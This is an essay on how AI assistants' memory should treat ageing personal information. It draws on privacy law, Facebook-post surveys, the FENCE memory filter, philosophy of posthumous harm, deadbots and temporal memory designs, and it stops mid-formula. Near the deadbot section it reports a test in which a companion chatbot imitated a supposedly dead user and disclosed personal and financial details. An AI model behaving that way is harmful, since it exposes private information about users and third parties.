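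Software could apply some of the criteria from *Hurbain* to the thousands of entries that assistants store about people, which are too many for individual hearings. The nature of the information, its age, its present use and the harm of bringing it up all matter in a private conversation, though fame and press freedom hardly do. The remedy in *Google Spain*, which made the notices harder to find without erasing them, is also a useful model for entries that an assistant should keep but not mention.

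Fixed periods work without a request, which matters because people can't object to entries they have forgotten or never knew about. A single period for every memory entry would be a mistake, since the New York waiting times ranged from about three to nine years across just three crimes. Separate periods for different types of information are more plausible. The system would also need a rule for when each period starts. If the period restarted whenever the assistant used an entry, the assistant could keep the entry indefinitely by bringing it up. Restarting the period only when the user raises the subject would avoid this.

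The SCHUFA judgment may also limit what agents can copy from elsewhere. Suppose a landlord's assistant finds a prospective tenant's debt discharge on the German website and saves it. A year later, the tenant applies for another of the landlord's flats. The official notice has gone, but the assistant still has its copy. The ruling was about credit agencies, but its reasoning would make it difficult to justify keeping the copy. Most of what people tell assistants has never been in a public register, so there is no official period to use as a time limit.

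Companies could also estimate how long entries stay relevant, much as criminologists do with arrests, by checking how often users confirm or correct entries of different ages. But an assistant can infer less from a user not mentioning something than an employer can from a record with no new arrests. Police records would usually show a new arrest, so eight years without one on record is good evidence that the person wasn't arrested again. A user who hasn't mentioned drinking for eight years may have stopped thinking about it, be drinking again, or talk to someone else about it.

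## What people want done with old information about themselves

An assistant can't tell from a user's silence whether he still wants it to remember the year he drank too much. Since 2009, several research teams have asked people what they want done with old information about themselves. Most asked about old Facebook posts, years before chatbots kept anything from one conversation to the next. Friends can read a Facebook post but usually can't read an assistant's memory, so these studies are better evidence of how people's wishes change with time than of what they want from an assistant.

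### Old posts on Facebook

In March 2012, Ayalon and Toch asked 193 American Facebook users to find their newest post and three older ones, from about 1, 15 and 27 months earlier (*Retrospective Privacy*, 2013). Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they would like their friends to see each post today. The average rating fell with the age of the post, from 3.87 for the newest to 3.51, 3.36 and 2.99. About 89% of participants were willing to share a recent post, 81% a post from a year earlier and 73% one from two years earlier.

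A post's age was still a poor predictor of individual answers. Its correlation with willingness to let friends see the post was -0.22, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how the answers ranked. Relevance mattered more, with a correlation of 0.47 between how relevant participants thought a post was and how willing they were to keep it on their profile. Participants would have considered deleting 230 of the 772 posts, giving irrelevance as the reason for 127 and a change in their point of view for 55.

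Ayalon and Toch call the loss of relevance "staleness". They use "anachronism" for posts that no longer fit because the person's life or friends have changed, which is closer to lapsed permission. Participants were less willing to keep a post on their profile if they had since been through a change such as moving, switching jobs or having a baby. Their willingness averaged 3.61 for these posts and 3.91 for the rest, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for time.

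Some of this reluctance may instead have been an objection to Facebook's Timeline, which was introduced only about three months before the survey and made old posts easy to browse. Participants had written their older posts for a site where few people would scroll back that far. But this can't explain the whole decline, because willingness to let friends see a post had already fallen noticeably after one month.

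Participants in this survey also judged posts of every age, so they could have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Ayalon and Toch's second study, *Not Even Past* (2017), was an experiment with 272 people in which different participants judged posts of different ages. People were again less willing to share older posts, and thought those posts represented them less well. According to their summary, the decline did not occur in every case. Posts aged better if people the user still interacted with had liked them, and younger users' posts aged faster. In slides, Toch (2023) estimates the effect on willingness to share at -0.30 for posts one to two years old and -0.42 for older ones. Only the second estimate was clearly statistically significant.

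Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *The post anachronism*, found nearly the opposite, that the audience people wanted for their posts stayed about the same over time. In one study, 63 people chose an audience for up to ten of their posts in the week they wrote them, then again one week and one month later. In another, 234 people judged posts from the past week and from a year earlier. Participants wanted a handful of posts to become more private and others more visible, and they expressed few privacy concerns about old posts, many of which they had forgotten.

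The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Nearly three quarters of Ayalon and Toch's participants were still willing to share a post after two years, so most of the decline could have come from a minority who changed their minds.

Bauer and colleagues also asked people to predict how their preferences would change, and the predictions were inaccurate. This is a serious problem for Mayer-Schönberger's expiration dates, which Ayalon and Toch had recommended for Facebook posts. Someone who can't predict what she will want in a month is unlikely to choose the right date for an entry that could last ten years.

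Later work covered longer periods. *Moving Beyond Set-It-And-Forget-It Privacy Settings on Social Media* (Mondal, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 78 Facebook users, most with accounts at least a decade old, reviewed the privacy settings of five of their posts. About 65% wanted to change at least one setting. They wanted to change 25.5% of the posts, with roughly equal numbers to be made more visible and less visible. Hiding all posts as they aged would therefore have gone against users' wishes for most of the posts reviewed.

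All these studies leave out posts that people had already deleted. In *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy Experiences, Expectations, and Measures*, Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2020) surveyed 191 people in Europe and the United States, 82% of whom had deleted a social media post. Participants estimated that about 35% of their deletions came more than a week after posting, and their main reason for deleting was that the post had become irrelevant with time. The old posts left on an account therefore tend to be ones its owner minded less, and the Facebook studies probably underestimate how often people stop wanting what they have shared.

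### Why some information becomes easier to share

An earlier study, *Disclosure and Timeliness* (Russell and Kramer-Duffield, 2009), suggested that people become more willing to share information as it ages. It collected 2,030 answers from 278 online workers about how old an item, such as a photo or a record of their location, had to be before they were comfortable sharing it with a given audience. The options ranged from "a few seconds ago" to "ten years ago", plus a refusal to share. In over 40% of the answers, people would share the item only after some time had passed. The paper proposed that social networks add a "Later Button" with a default delay of one month.

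The wording of the question made this result more likely. Every option except refusal implied that an item would stay shareable once it was old enough, so someone willing to share a party photo tonight but not in ten years had no way to say so. The study could therefore detect release, where a use becomes acceptable with time, but not decay, where it becomes unacceptable.

The Facebook studies had the reverse limitation. They began with posts that people had already shared, so they left out anything people were holding back until later. For example, a woman might wait until she is home to post her holiday photos, so that strangers don't learn that her house is empty, and then lose interest in the photos after two years. The 2009 survey could record that she became willing to share the photos, but only the Facebook studies could record that she later lost interest in them.

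The type of information also matters. In *My Past Dictates my Present* (2021), Mirza and Pöpper thought that earlier teams had disagreed partly because they considered the age of posts but not their content. They asked 209 online workers, mostly from the United States and India, to scroll back three years and find one post about personal matters and one about a sensitive subject such as politics or religion, though not everyone could find both.

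| Attitude to a three-year-old post | Personal | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Uneasy about sharing it again | 45% | 52% |
| Uneasy about keeping it available | 25% | 35% |
| Wanted to change who could see it | 18% | 22% |
| Wanted to delete it | 22% | 33% |

The first two rows may overstate the unease, since Mirza and Pöpper counted people who answered "possibly" as uneasy. But the gap between the rows shows that many people who wouldn't post something again were content to leave it where it was. For an assistant, the closest equivalents are mentioning an old fact unprompted and letting the user find it in a list of memories.

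The audience for old information changes too. The median participant in Mondal and colleagues' study had four times as many Facebook friends in 2018 as in 2009. A post shared with "friends" in 2009 was therefore visible to many more people in 2018, even though its privacy setting hadn't changed. In contextual integrity, this is a change of recipient, and it could make people want to hide old posts even if the posts' age didn't bother them. Something similar happens when a user connects a private assistant to his email and it can then write to his contacts.

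People may also want to keep old information for themselves while hiding it from others. Huang, Vitak and Tausczik (2020), in *You Don't Have To Know My Past*, studied a setting on the Chinese social network WeChat Moments that hides posts from other people after three days, one month or six months but leaves them visible to their author. More than 100 million people were using the setting by January 2019. The researchers interviewed 16 users, all international students at an American university, and 13 of them had set a limit. Interviewees said the limit helped them manage how they appeared to others as they matured. Bauer and colleagues' participants similarly valued old posts for reminiscence, which automatic deletion would have prevented. An assistant could likewise keep old entries available for the user to look up but stop using them in its answers.

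### What people want assistants to forget

The survey by Xu and colleagues is the most direct evidence about AI memory. They sorted the 179 incidents, all reported by people in the United States, into 15 categories of information that users wanted an AI system to forget. Some are familiar from privacy laws and policies: identifying details, health, finances, legal proceedings, sexual and bodily matters, ethnic background, and religious or political beliefs. The others are career-sensitive information, romantic relationships, family, conflicts with friends or colleagues, emotional vulnerability, negative self-image, traumatic events, and stigmatised activities such as drug use.

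People might accept an assistant remembering some details about a subject but not others. For example, a user might be happy for it to know that she works in technology but not that she is looking for another job. Participants also couldn't always realistically withhold information. Some had needed help with a legal problem or their sexual health, and others had written while distressed, drunk or short of sleep.

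Xu and colleagues classified the incidents by what people had disclosed, not by how old the information was. The survey is therefore good evidence that people can want help with a problem without wanting a lasting record of it, but weak evidence that their permission expires.

The researchers then built a system called FENCE, which filters conversations before they reach an assistant's memory. Users choose which of the 15 categories to protect, and all are selected by default. A small language model checks each message against the chosen categories. If it finds a match, FENCE immediately excludes the whole conversation from memory and deletes it after 24 hours. Users can extend this period to three days or a week. They can also keep the conversation in their chat history without adding it to memory, or let the assistant remember it as normal.

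These defaults could cause problems for the man who told his assistant four facts. His penicillin allergy is health information, and his bad year would count as a stigmatised activity, a category that covers addiction and recovery. Unless he intervened, FENCE would delete both conversations the next day. The assistant would never embarrass him over the wedding menu, but it also couldn't warn him about an antibiotic or, if he was tempted to drink again, remind him what had helped before.

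Xu and colleagues recognise that someone may want an assistant to remember an allergy but no other health information, and FENCE shows a notice so that users can make exceptions. They defend strict defaults by arguing that users can restore useful information more easily than they can undo an unwanted memory. This argument is convincing for a passing confession of loneliness but less so for the allergy, because the user may assume the assistant knows about it and find out otherwise only when it recommends the wrong drug.

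The small model also makes mistakes. Three researchers labeled 1,300 test messages, more than half synthetic, with the categories that applied. The model found 82% of the labels that at least two researchers agreed on, and 68% of the labels it assigned were correct. Larger models found about 94%, but their labels were no more likely to be correct. A missed label doesn't always matter, since one match is enough to protect a conversation.

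Fifteen people compared FENCE with ordinary memory controls in sessions of about an hour, using invented scenarios based on their own experiences. With the ordinary controls, only three found the memory settings without help, while seven asked the assistant to forget. Twelve of the 15 found it easier to understand what FENCE would remember and why, and the median trust rating rose from 3 to 4. The study found no clear reduction in mental effort. The sessions were too short to show whether people would later miss what FENCE had deleted. Bauer and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since FENCE also asks people to decide now what they will want later.

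### Telling an assistant once

Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults, who had more reason than most people to want an assistant to remember. Seven welcomed it when an assistant remembered information about their disability or body in later conversations. One complained that a smart speaker "just cannot remember I'm blind". The researchers point out that memory is an accessibility feature for people who type slowly, and that much of the harm would fall on disabled users if designers weakened it to protect privacy.

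But assistants with memory also treated what people had said for one task as a general fact about them. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. After that, whenever it suggested a glass of water before bed, it also told them to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. When the same participant asked another assistant about going to dinner with a friend, it said the place didn't suit a diet the participant had discussed elsewhere. A third assistant, used by someone who did research for clients, recorded a client's details as the user's own.

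Two participants thought an assistant should bring up an old disclosure only if it was relevant to the current request. One of them also wanted it to explain what information it was using and why. Neither requirement depends on the information's age. A wheelchair user, for example, still needs step-free restaurants after ten years. Most of the complaints were about facts coming up in the wrong place or too often, which can happen within a day.

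When participants did discuss how long an assistant should keep information, they disagreed. One didn't want it to save anything medical. Another wanted it to remember everything, as long as nobody else could get into the account. The participant who proposed a one-year limit took a position in between. Taheri and colleagues say that 12 interviews can show how people reason but not how common each view is.

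Both studies support recording why a person disclosed something as well as what they disclosed. Suppose a user with a broken leg asks for step-free restaurants. If the assistant records only that she "needs step-free access", the entry would mislead it after two months. Recording the reason too would let it work out when she no longer needs it.

### From preferences to norms

Even if most people preferred not to hear about their past, that wouldn't establish a norm against mentioning it. A norm governs what other people may do, and someone can want friends to forget an embarrassing haircut without thinking it wrong of them to remember it. Ayalon and Toch asked people what they would like their friends to see, so their study measured preferences rather than norms.

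Minaei and colleagues came closer to measuring a norm. They used contextual integrity to construct 900 situations in which someone notices that a person has deleted a post, varying who noticed, how, whom the post was about and why it was deleted. Participants judged how acceptable each situation was, and were much more concerned about companies and governments noticing than about family, friends or colleagues. Researchers could use the same method for assistants by varying the age of an entry and asking separately whether the assistant may keep it, use it without saying so, or mention it.

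A norm should also apply to the people who benefit from it. Mirza and Pöpper asked the online workers what they did when strangers sent them friend requests. For most requests, 60% looked through the stranger's old posts, and 42% worried about the stranger seeing theirs. Across this group and a second one of 89 students, 39% were both curious about others' pasts and concerned about their own. Wanting to avoid scrutiny that one applies to others is poor evidence of a norm against judging people by old posts. Such a norm could still exist, since people break plenty of rules they believe in.

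People's actions also differ from their stated wishes. In Ayalon and Toch's 2012 survey, people were only slightly more likely to intend to delete older posts. The correlation was 0.08, and significant only after the researchers adjusted for how each participant used the scale. Some people may not have cared enough to act, some may have wanted to keep the posts for themselves, and others may not have known what they could do. About a third of Mirza and Pöpper's participants had never heard of Facebook's tool for limiting the audience of old posts. An agent would therefore be wrong to treat a user's failure to delete an entry as permission to keep using it.

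The samples and short time spans are also reasons for caution. Most participants were paid online workers or students, many of them American, and norms can vary between countries. Mirza and Pöpper's American participants, for instance, were more likely than the Indian ones to check a stranger's old posts. Bauer and colleagues followed people for only one month, and most of the other researchers compared older and newer posts at a single moment. Such comparisons can't separate the effect of a post's age from the effect of having written it in a different period of life.

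Even a larger and better survey couldn't establish what people are entitled to. A dishonest financial adviser would have no better claim to have clients forget his record if every dishonest adviser wanted the same. Conversely, if only one user in a hundred minded hearing about an old panic attack, her assistant should still stop mentioning it when she asked, because the information is about her and only she hears it.

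Survey averages are mainly useful to a private assistant for choosing defaults, which govern what it does before the user has expressed a wish. They become less useful for this as information ages. In Ayalon and Toch's survey, people's willingness to let friends see a post varied more for older posts, with the standard deviation rising from 1.27 for the newest to 1.54 for the oldest. Some old posts had become irrelevant, while others had perhaps become nostalgic. If the same is true of an assistant's memories, it has more reason to ask the user about a five-year-old entry than about one from last week.

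Xu and colleagues' categories also include information about family and partners, but the people who reported these incidents had disclosed that information themselves. Their wishes are therefore not evidence of what Dana would want done with an old salary figure.

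## Information about people who have died

Unlike Dana, who could object to the salary entry on learning of it, people who have died can't object, consent or change, and they don't benefit from a more tactful assistant. The argument from personal change is much weaker for them, because nobody needs room to develop after death. Yet many people would be disturbed if a company published the chats of a man who died last month, and much less disturbed if a historian published the diary of a man who died in 1700. This suggests that the dead have some claim over their digital remains (the data they leave behind) and that the claim weakens with time, though philosophers dispute both points.

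### Whether anyone can wrong the dead

The philosopher Ernest Partridge argued that nobody can harm the dead, because an interest has to belong to someone and a dead person no longer exists to have one. *The interests of the dead* explains that he also denied that the living have responsibilities to the dead. On this view, publishing a dead man's chats could still be wrong, but only because of living people, such as a widow who learns from them that her husband was unhappy with her.

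Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, takes the opposite view. The argument has roughly three steps:

1. To harm people is to thwart their interests, meaning the stakes they have in how things turn out.
2. An event can thwart an interest without the person ever finding out.
3. Some interests, such as wanting a good reputation or wanting one's children to do well, concern events that may happen after one's death.

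Feinberg argues that an event after someone's death can harm them. He compares two versions of a man who spends thirty years building an institution. In one, it collapses a month before he dies, and his friends hide the news from him. In the other, it collapses within a year after he dies. The man never learns of the collapse in either version, so Feinberg sees no relevant difference in the harm. In a third version, after the man dies, conspirators break their solemn promises to him and reveal his secret plans. Feinberg asks whom they have betrayed, if not him. By similar reasoning, a company would betray a dead user if it revealed what they had told its assistant in confidence.

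Geoffrey Scarre's *Speaking of the Dead* follows Feinberg's later work in holding that when a man's secrets come out after his death, the person harmed is the man as he was when he was alive. The disclosure doesn't have to change the past for this to be true. A student who fails an exam turns out to have studied in vain, though she couldn't have known this while studying. In the same way, the man turns out to have failed to protect his secrets. Scarre accepts that this view is controversial.

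If the victim is the person as they were when alive, the time since death makes no difference. On Scarre's view, a lie about Cleopatra is as wrong as a lie about Diana, Princess of Wales, leaving aside the distress to people who knew Diana. But a claim can still end, because most people care what their family and friends will think of them and care little what strangers will think centuries later. Suppose the man who stopped drinking never wanted his children to learn about his bad year. His interest in keeping it from them remains just as strong until the last of them dies, after which they can no longer find out.

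Don Herzog argues that the interest in reputation survives death, and Williams (2018) objects that Herzog doesn't adequately discuss why and how that interest fades. Scarre's view may answer this objection. If Scarre is right, no single person's interest has to fade, but fewer dead people still have one as the audiences they cared about die out.

Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi treat people's data as part of who they are, more like a body than a car. In their view, the data left after death are an informational corpse, and a company that reshapes them to attract customers violates human dignity, whether or not the dead person cared about reputation. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, they propose modelling the rules for digital remains on those for human remains in archaeological exhibitions. The analogy is imperfect, since anyone can copy a file without disturbing the original. It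 also fits a long record of someone's worries and plans much better than a stored bank password, which is hardly part of a person.

Archaeology offers mixed evidence about whether the claims of the dead weaken with time. Museums are supposed to treat bones of any age with respect, so the claim to dignity doesn't seem to weaken. De Baets (2023), in *Posthumous Dignity of Dead Persons*, likewise argues that the living have duties of respect and protection towards the dead, a community of about 100 billion people. But archaeologists dig up ancient graves and leave recent ones alone. Scarre quotes a fictional archaeologist who thinks that someone who has kept his grave goods for two thousand years "ought to be satisfied". Perhaps the dead eventually lose the claim to be left undisturbed but keep the claim not to be degraded. If so, a historian could read very old chats, but a company still couldn't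 use them to sell things.

On Partridge's view, the reasons for restraint fade as the people who would mind die. One reason lasts longer, which is that living users have an interest in what will happen to their own chats. Someone who expected her children to read everything after her death would confide less in an assistant now. To keep the trust of the living, companies would have to protect the chats of all dead users, including those who left no family. They wouldn't have to do so forever, since few people hold back because of what someone might read centuries from now.

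The three views therefore agree about most recent deaths. They disagree when a man dies without family or friends and his assistant holds a secret he wanted kept. Feinberg thinks revealing it would wrong him. Öhman and Floridi think that depends on whether the disclosure treats him with dignity. Partridge thinks the only harm it could do is to damage the trust of living people.

### Fading claims and growing historical value

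Soon after a user dies, relatives may need to find an insurance policy or cancel a subscription, and the user's chats could help. That need passes within months, but the chats could embarrass or hurt people for decades. After a century, almost nobody who knew the user is alive, and the chats may be good evidence of what ordinary people worried about in the 2020s. In Sartor's terms, the harm H(t) falls slowly, while the benefit B(t) falls quickly and then rises. Opening the chats could therefore be justified in the first weeks, unjustified for most of a lifetime, and justified again later.

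Bennett and Bennett (2026), in *Big Tech is Becoming the Executor of the Dead*, describe online traces as a new kind of historical record and propose public repositories to keep it apart from commercial use. Historians can benefit only if someone preserves the record through the decades when nobody should read it. If a company deletes everything after two years, it protects the dead person's family but destroys the record. A sealed archive would protect the family and preserve the record, but it is hard to justify for users who never agreed to it, especially those who wanted their chats deleted.

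Some private claims also grow. A chat about an inherited disease may reveal something about grandchildren who weren't born when the user died.

### Data protection after death

The GDPR does not apply to the personal data of the dead, but Recital 27 allows member states to make their own rules. Denmark's Data Protection Act extends the GDPR's protection for ten years after a death. France lets people leave instructions about keeping, erasing or passing on their data. If someone leaves none, the heirs have limited rights, such as getting the information they need to settle the estate and having accounts closed.

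The Danish rule protects people who never considered the matter, but its protection ends at the same time for every kind of information, even if a widow who would be hurt by disclosure is still alive. The French rule can follow what each person wanted, as Feinberg's theory would recommend, but it does less for people who left no instructions. According to Bennett and Bennett, most users never formally arrange what should happen to their data.

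In the United States, privacy rights generally end at death. Most states let executors manage digital assets, but executors usually need the dead person's consent to read messages. In one New York case that Bennett and Bennett describe, a court gave a surviving spouse the contacts and calendar from a Google account but not the emails.

The law protects the dead less than many people expect. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) cites a survey of 165 people in Dublin, most of whom thought that personal data remain personal after death. Storage limitation is usually hard to apply to personalisation because it is hard to say when that purpose is complete. It is clearly complete when the user dies, but in countries without a rule like Denmark's, the user's data lose the GDPR's protection at the same time.

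A user model keeps some protection after the user dies because it also contains information about other people. If the man with the four facts died, the GDPR would still cover Dana's salary and his friend's diagnosis.

### A user model that outlives its user

When a user dies, many stored entries become outdated at once, such as "the user is allergic to penicillin". The provider's response depends mostly on its own rules, which mainly cover accounts rather than agent memory.

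According to OpenAI's help page *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, someone can request the deletion of a dead person's account without access to that person's email. OpenAI reviews each request. After deleting an account, it removes the data within 30 days, except for a limited set that it may keep longer where the law requires or permits. The page describes no way for relatives to read the chats or the memory summary. If nobody makes a request, the chats may stay. According to the personal blog veda.ng, a December 2025 review by the news site Ars Technica found that ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until someone deletes them.

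Google lets users decide in advance who may download their data after a period of inactivity, and whether to delete the account. If a user makes no such plan, Google may delete the account after two years of inactivity. Google's *Submit a request regarding a deceased user's account* says the company can close an account at the request of immediate family and sometimes provides its contents. Microsoft requires a subpoena or court order before it will consider releasing anything, according to Bennett and Bennett. Anthropic's *Deleting Claude accounts* explains how a logged-in user can export and delete data. Veda.ng summarises estate-planning guides from June 2026 that found no procedure at Anthropic for bereaved relatives.

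Keeping a user model does little harm while nobody reads it, though a breach or a change of policy could expose it later. Letting heirs read it is a much bigger step, since the user may have confided in an assistant precisely because it wasn't a relative. The man's children could learn about his bad year, and his new partner could read what he said about Dana. If heirs only need to find an insurance policy, the provider could search the account for them and release just the relevant documents.

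Sometimes people other than the heirs have a strong reason to see the chats. In August 2025, a Connecticut man who had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT killed his mother and then himself. According to veda.ng, his mother's estate wanted to use the complete chat history, and OpenAI refused, citing a confidentiality term that the son had accepted. If the son still has a claim to privacy after death, the claims of his mother and her surviving family could outweigh it.

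Deleting the user model also has risks, since it can't be undone and relatives may disagree about it. When van Kempen and colleagues told ChatGPT that an account had belonged to a friend who died, it indicated that it could delete the chat history and memory without checking whether the user was dead. Anyone who knew the password could have made the same request.

### Simulating the dead

A simulation trained on a dead man's chats produces statements he never made, so it can misrepresent him as well as expose him. A user model is a poor basis for such a simulation because, as Dash and colleagues found, some entries have little support in what the user said. The simulation could repeat these errors to his children in his own voice.

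The Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska use invented scenarios to examine simulations of dead people, which they call deadbots. They distinguish three people whose interests can conflict: the person whose data go into the simulation, the person who holds the data after the death, and the person who talks to the simulation.

In the first scenario, Bianca's grandmother Laura has been dead for seven years. Bianca is no longer grieving, and uploads Laura's messages to a free service that imitates her. While Bianca is cooking Laura's carbonara recipe, the simulation advises her to order carbonara from a delivery company instead. She feels she has disrespected Laura, but the service lets her delete only her own account, not the simulation. Time has eased Bianca's grief but has not made the advertisement more acceptable. This fits Öhman and Floridi's view better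 than the view that only the grief of the living matters.

In another scenario, Henry, who is dying, secretly makes a simulation of himself for his adult children and pays for twenty years in advance. His son ignores it and receives a stream of messages. His daughter finds it comforting at first and then exhausting, but the company refuses to switch it off because its contract is with Henry. Here Henry's wishes are clear, but following them for twenty years harms the people he wanted to help. Even if Feinberg is right that Henry's interest survives his death, it shouldn't necessarily outweigh his children's interests.

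In the third scenario, a dying mother prepares a simulation of herself for her eight-year-old son, who becomes confused when it starts to describe meeting him in person. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend restricting these services to adults, warning users of the risks, and requiring consent from both the dead person and the people who talk to the simulation. They also want companies to have a dignified way of retiring simulations, including automatically after a period of disuse. Öhman and Floridi would forbid people to simulate relatives who never agreed to it. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think that companies couldn't easily verify consent, so they suggest that the service ask users questions instead, such as whether the dead person ever discussed how they wanted to be remembered. This is easier to apply than a ban but much weaker, since Bianca could answer the questions and continue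 whatever her answers were.

Van Kempen and colleagues suggest that consent could also have a time limit, with people allowing the use of their data for five or ten years after death, followed by deletion or a new agreement. Someone else would have to make any new agreement, so deletion is the safer default. Many people may not want to give even limited consent. Van Kempen and colleagues cite a survey of 2,749 people in Japan in which only about 20% would allow commercial use of their digital footprint after death in return for payment during their lifetime.

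Existing products differ in how they handle these requests. Van Kempen and colleagues set up six accounts with invented personal details, then asked the chatbots to imitate the supposedly dead user. ChatGPT declined, while the companion app Replika agreed, and also disclosed personal and financial information. With three accounts for each product, this was a small test, and the products may have changed since 2025. Bennett and Bennett report that Meta has patented a system that could keep liking and commenting on posts in a dead user's name. Meta said it had no plans to build it, according to *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*

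### When a living user's relative dies

An assistant is more likely to deal with the death of someone in its user's life than with the death of the user. Suppose a woman has told her assistant that her mother loves gardening and had breast cancer in her forties. Her mother dies in March. If the woman doesn't mention it, the assistant may suggest a rose bush for her mother's birthday in May. The entry about gardening is outdated, and the assistant could correct it as soon as the woman mentioned the death.

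Once the entry is correct, the assistant still has to decide when to mention the woman's mother. In the first spring after the death, even an accurate reference might upset her while she is trying to plan a work trip. A few years later, she might be planting her own garden and be glad that the assistant remembers which roses her mother grew. Another user might welcome such reminders from the first week, or might never want them. The date of the death is a reason to be careful, but the assistant should base its decision on how the woman talks about her mother.

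Deleting everything about her mother would prevent painful reminders, but it would also remove the information about the roses and the cancer. The family history of cancer can affect when doctors recommend that the woman start screening, and it remains relevant after her mother's death.

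## How a memory system can record age, validity and permission

The simplest way to record an entry's age is a single timestamp. Suppose the assistant saves the user's four facts on 12 January 2026, each with that date. In 2031 it can work out that all four entries are five years old, but it can't tell from the date that he finished the antibiotics within a week and may still be allergic to penicillin. *Time and Space* (2026), a paper on memory for personal agents, explains that a timestamp is an attribute of a memory, not the period during which a fact holds.

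A timestamp can also put events in the wrong year. The user's bad year of drinking was 2025, but the entry about it is dated 2026, when he mentioned it. *SodaMem* (2026) describes a memory system that avoids this by separately storing when the user mentioned something, when it happened and how long it was true.

### When a fact was true and when the system stored it

Database designers distinguish valid time, when a fact was true, from recording time, when the system stored it. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) notes that the database language SQL has supported both since 2011, but that most applications make little use of this support. The paper uses the older name "transaction time" for recording time.

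Suppose the user tells the assistant in June 2028 that he and Dana separated in March and that he has paid the bills since then. A system with both kinds of time could store this as follows:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | End recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana pays the bills | Unknown | March 2028 | January 2026 | June 2028 |
| The user pays the bills | March 2028 | | June 2028 | |

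The valid times show that the user was paying the bills in April 2028. The recording times show that the assistant still had Dana on file that month, which explains why it told him to check with Dana about the gas bill.

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe Zep, a commercial memory service that keeps all four dates. Zep stores facts in a knowledge graph, a network of people and things linked by facts about them. When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related stored facts. If two facts contradict each other over the same period, Zep sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. "Dana pays the bills" would therefore end in March, when the arrangement changed, not in June, when the user mentioned it. Zep keeps the old fact and its link to the original message, and gives the model each fact with its range of dates.

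*Less Context, More Accuracy* (Wang, 2026) presents Engram, which works similarly but calls a language model less often. It splits each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "user, works at, Tencent". If the user later says he works at Moonshot AI, the new fact has the same subject and relation but a different object, which suggests that something has changed. When the contradiction is clear, Engram marks the old fact as ended without consulting a model. But a different object doesn't always replace the old one, since someone who mentions a peanut allergy may still be allergic to penicillin. Engram therefore checks whether the new fact only adds detail, and sends ambiguous cases to a model.

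In Wang's test of 500 questions about long chat histories, a model answered 83.6% correctly using the text that Engram selected and 73.2% using the whole history. It got 87.5% right on questions about facts that had changed. Wang ran each version once and hasn't yet tested Engram's parts separately, so removing irrelevant text may have helped more than the dates did.

Systems like these deliberately keep facts that are no longer true, which helps when a user needs old addresses for a visa form. But Engram never erases a contradicted fact, so it would also keep Dana's old salary after the separation. An end date shows that a fact is no longer true, but not whether the assistant may still keep it.

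An empty end date is also ambiguous. If the user never mentions the separation, nothing contradicts the entry about Dana, so the system leaves its end date blank. The blank could mean that Dana still pays the bills, or only that nobody has told the assistant otherwise.

### Scores that fade with time

Many systems instead give each memory a score that falls as it ages. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, base theirs on the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve:

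R = e^(−t/S)

R is the memory's retention, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. S is the memory's strength, which starts at 1, and t is the time since the system last recalled it. Each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to 0, so frequently recalled memories fade more slowly.

*Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) uses this formula, measures t in days and deletes memories whose retention falls below a threshold. If the threshold were 0.05, the system would delete the penicillin allergy after three days unless it had recalled the entry. If it had recalled the bad year 100 times while suggesting recipes, S would be 101, and that entry's retention would be 0.74 a month after the last recall. The entry would reach the threshold after ten months without a recall.

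This is nearly the opposite of what the user needs. The entry he would be embarrassed to hear about gets stronger whenever the assistant uses it, even if he never raises the subject. The entry about his allergy disappears because he hasn't had an infection.

Zhong and colleagues call their forgetting formula exploratory and highly simplified, and they intended it to make a companion chatbot seem more natural. Their simulated histories covered only ten days, and the tests of the later companion system didn't simulate the passage of time, so neither project provides evidence about how the formula performs over years.

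*Generative Agents* (2023) uses a different score for the characters in a simulated village. It adds up three numbers for each memory, each scaled from 0 to 1:

- Recency falls by 0.5% for each hour of game time since the character last retrieved the memory, so it halves in about six days.
- Importance comes from a language model, which rates how poignant the memory is from 1 to 10. The instructions give brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10.
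- Relevance measures how similar the memory is to the current situation.

The model rates importance only once, when the character forms the memory, so a painful memory keeps its high rating forever. This makes sense for a fictional character, who should be preoccupied by a break-up. In an assistant it could push painful facts into unrelated answers. Suppose the user asks about treating an infection, and the assistant used the bad year yesterday but has never used the allergy. With invented but plausible numbers, the scores could be:

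| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bad year | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| The penicillin allergy | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The allergy would still reach the model if there were room for both, but the bad year would rank higher for a question about antibiotics.

Some newer systems directly favor emotional memories. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) includes emotional salience in a memory's strength, so it keeps a distressing fact longer than a dull one it has used equally often.

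Designers could protect the allergy by rating it as important. In *FadeMem* (2026), more important memories decay more slowly. But the protection would have to be very strong. If a memory's score normally halved in six days, decaying a hundred times more slowly would still leave the allergy with only 12% of its score after five years. *ElephantBroker* (2026) counts a fact's age from its last use, so that old but useful facts aren't penalized for their age. If a fact has never been recalled, the system counts from the day it was stored. It uses this age to identify stale knowledge, so an allergy that hadn't come up for five years would look stale.

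These scores mostly estimate whether a system will need a memory soon, and past use is reasonable evidence of that. Past use is much weaker evidence of whether the memory is true, and no evidence that the user wants to hear about it.

### Estimating whether a fact is still true

A system can estimate truth separately. Suppose that a fact is equally likely to end in any month, however long it has already lasted. The probability that it still holds is then:

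P(still true) = e^(−rate × time)

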